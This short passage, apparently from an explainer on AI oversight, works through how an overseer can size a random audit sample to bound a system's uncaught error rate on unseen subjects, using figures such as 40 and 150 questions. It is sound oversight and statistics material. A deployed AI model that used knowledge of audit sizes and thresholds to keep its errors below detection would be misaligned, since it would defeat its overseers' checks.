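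An overseer can test this argument with a fairly small sample. If unseen subjects make up 12% of questions, they contribute fewer uncaught errors than familiar ones as long as their uncaught error rate is below about 7.3%. Finding no uncaught errors in 40 randomly chosen questions on unseen subjects would be just enough to show this with 95% confidence. But a system with a true rate of 2% would have only a 45% chance of passing that test, so it is more sensible to use a larger sample and allow a few errors. Three uncaught errors in 150 questions would give an upper limit of about 5%.
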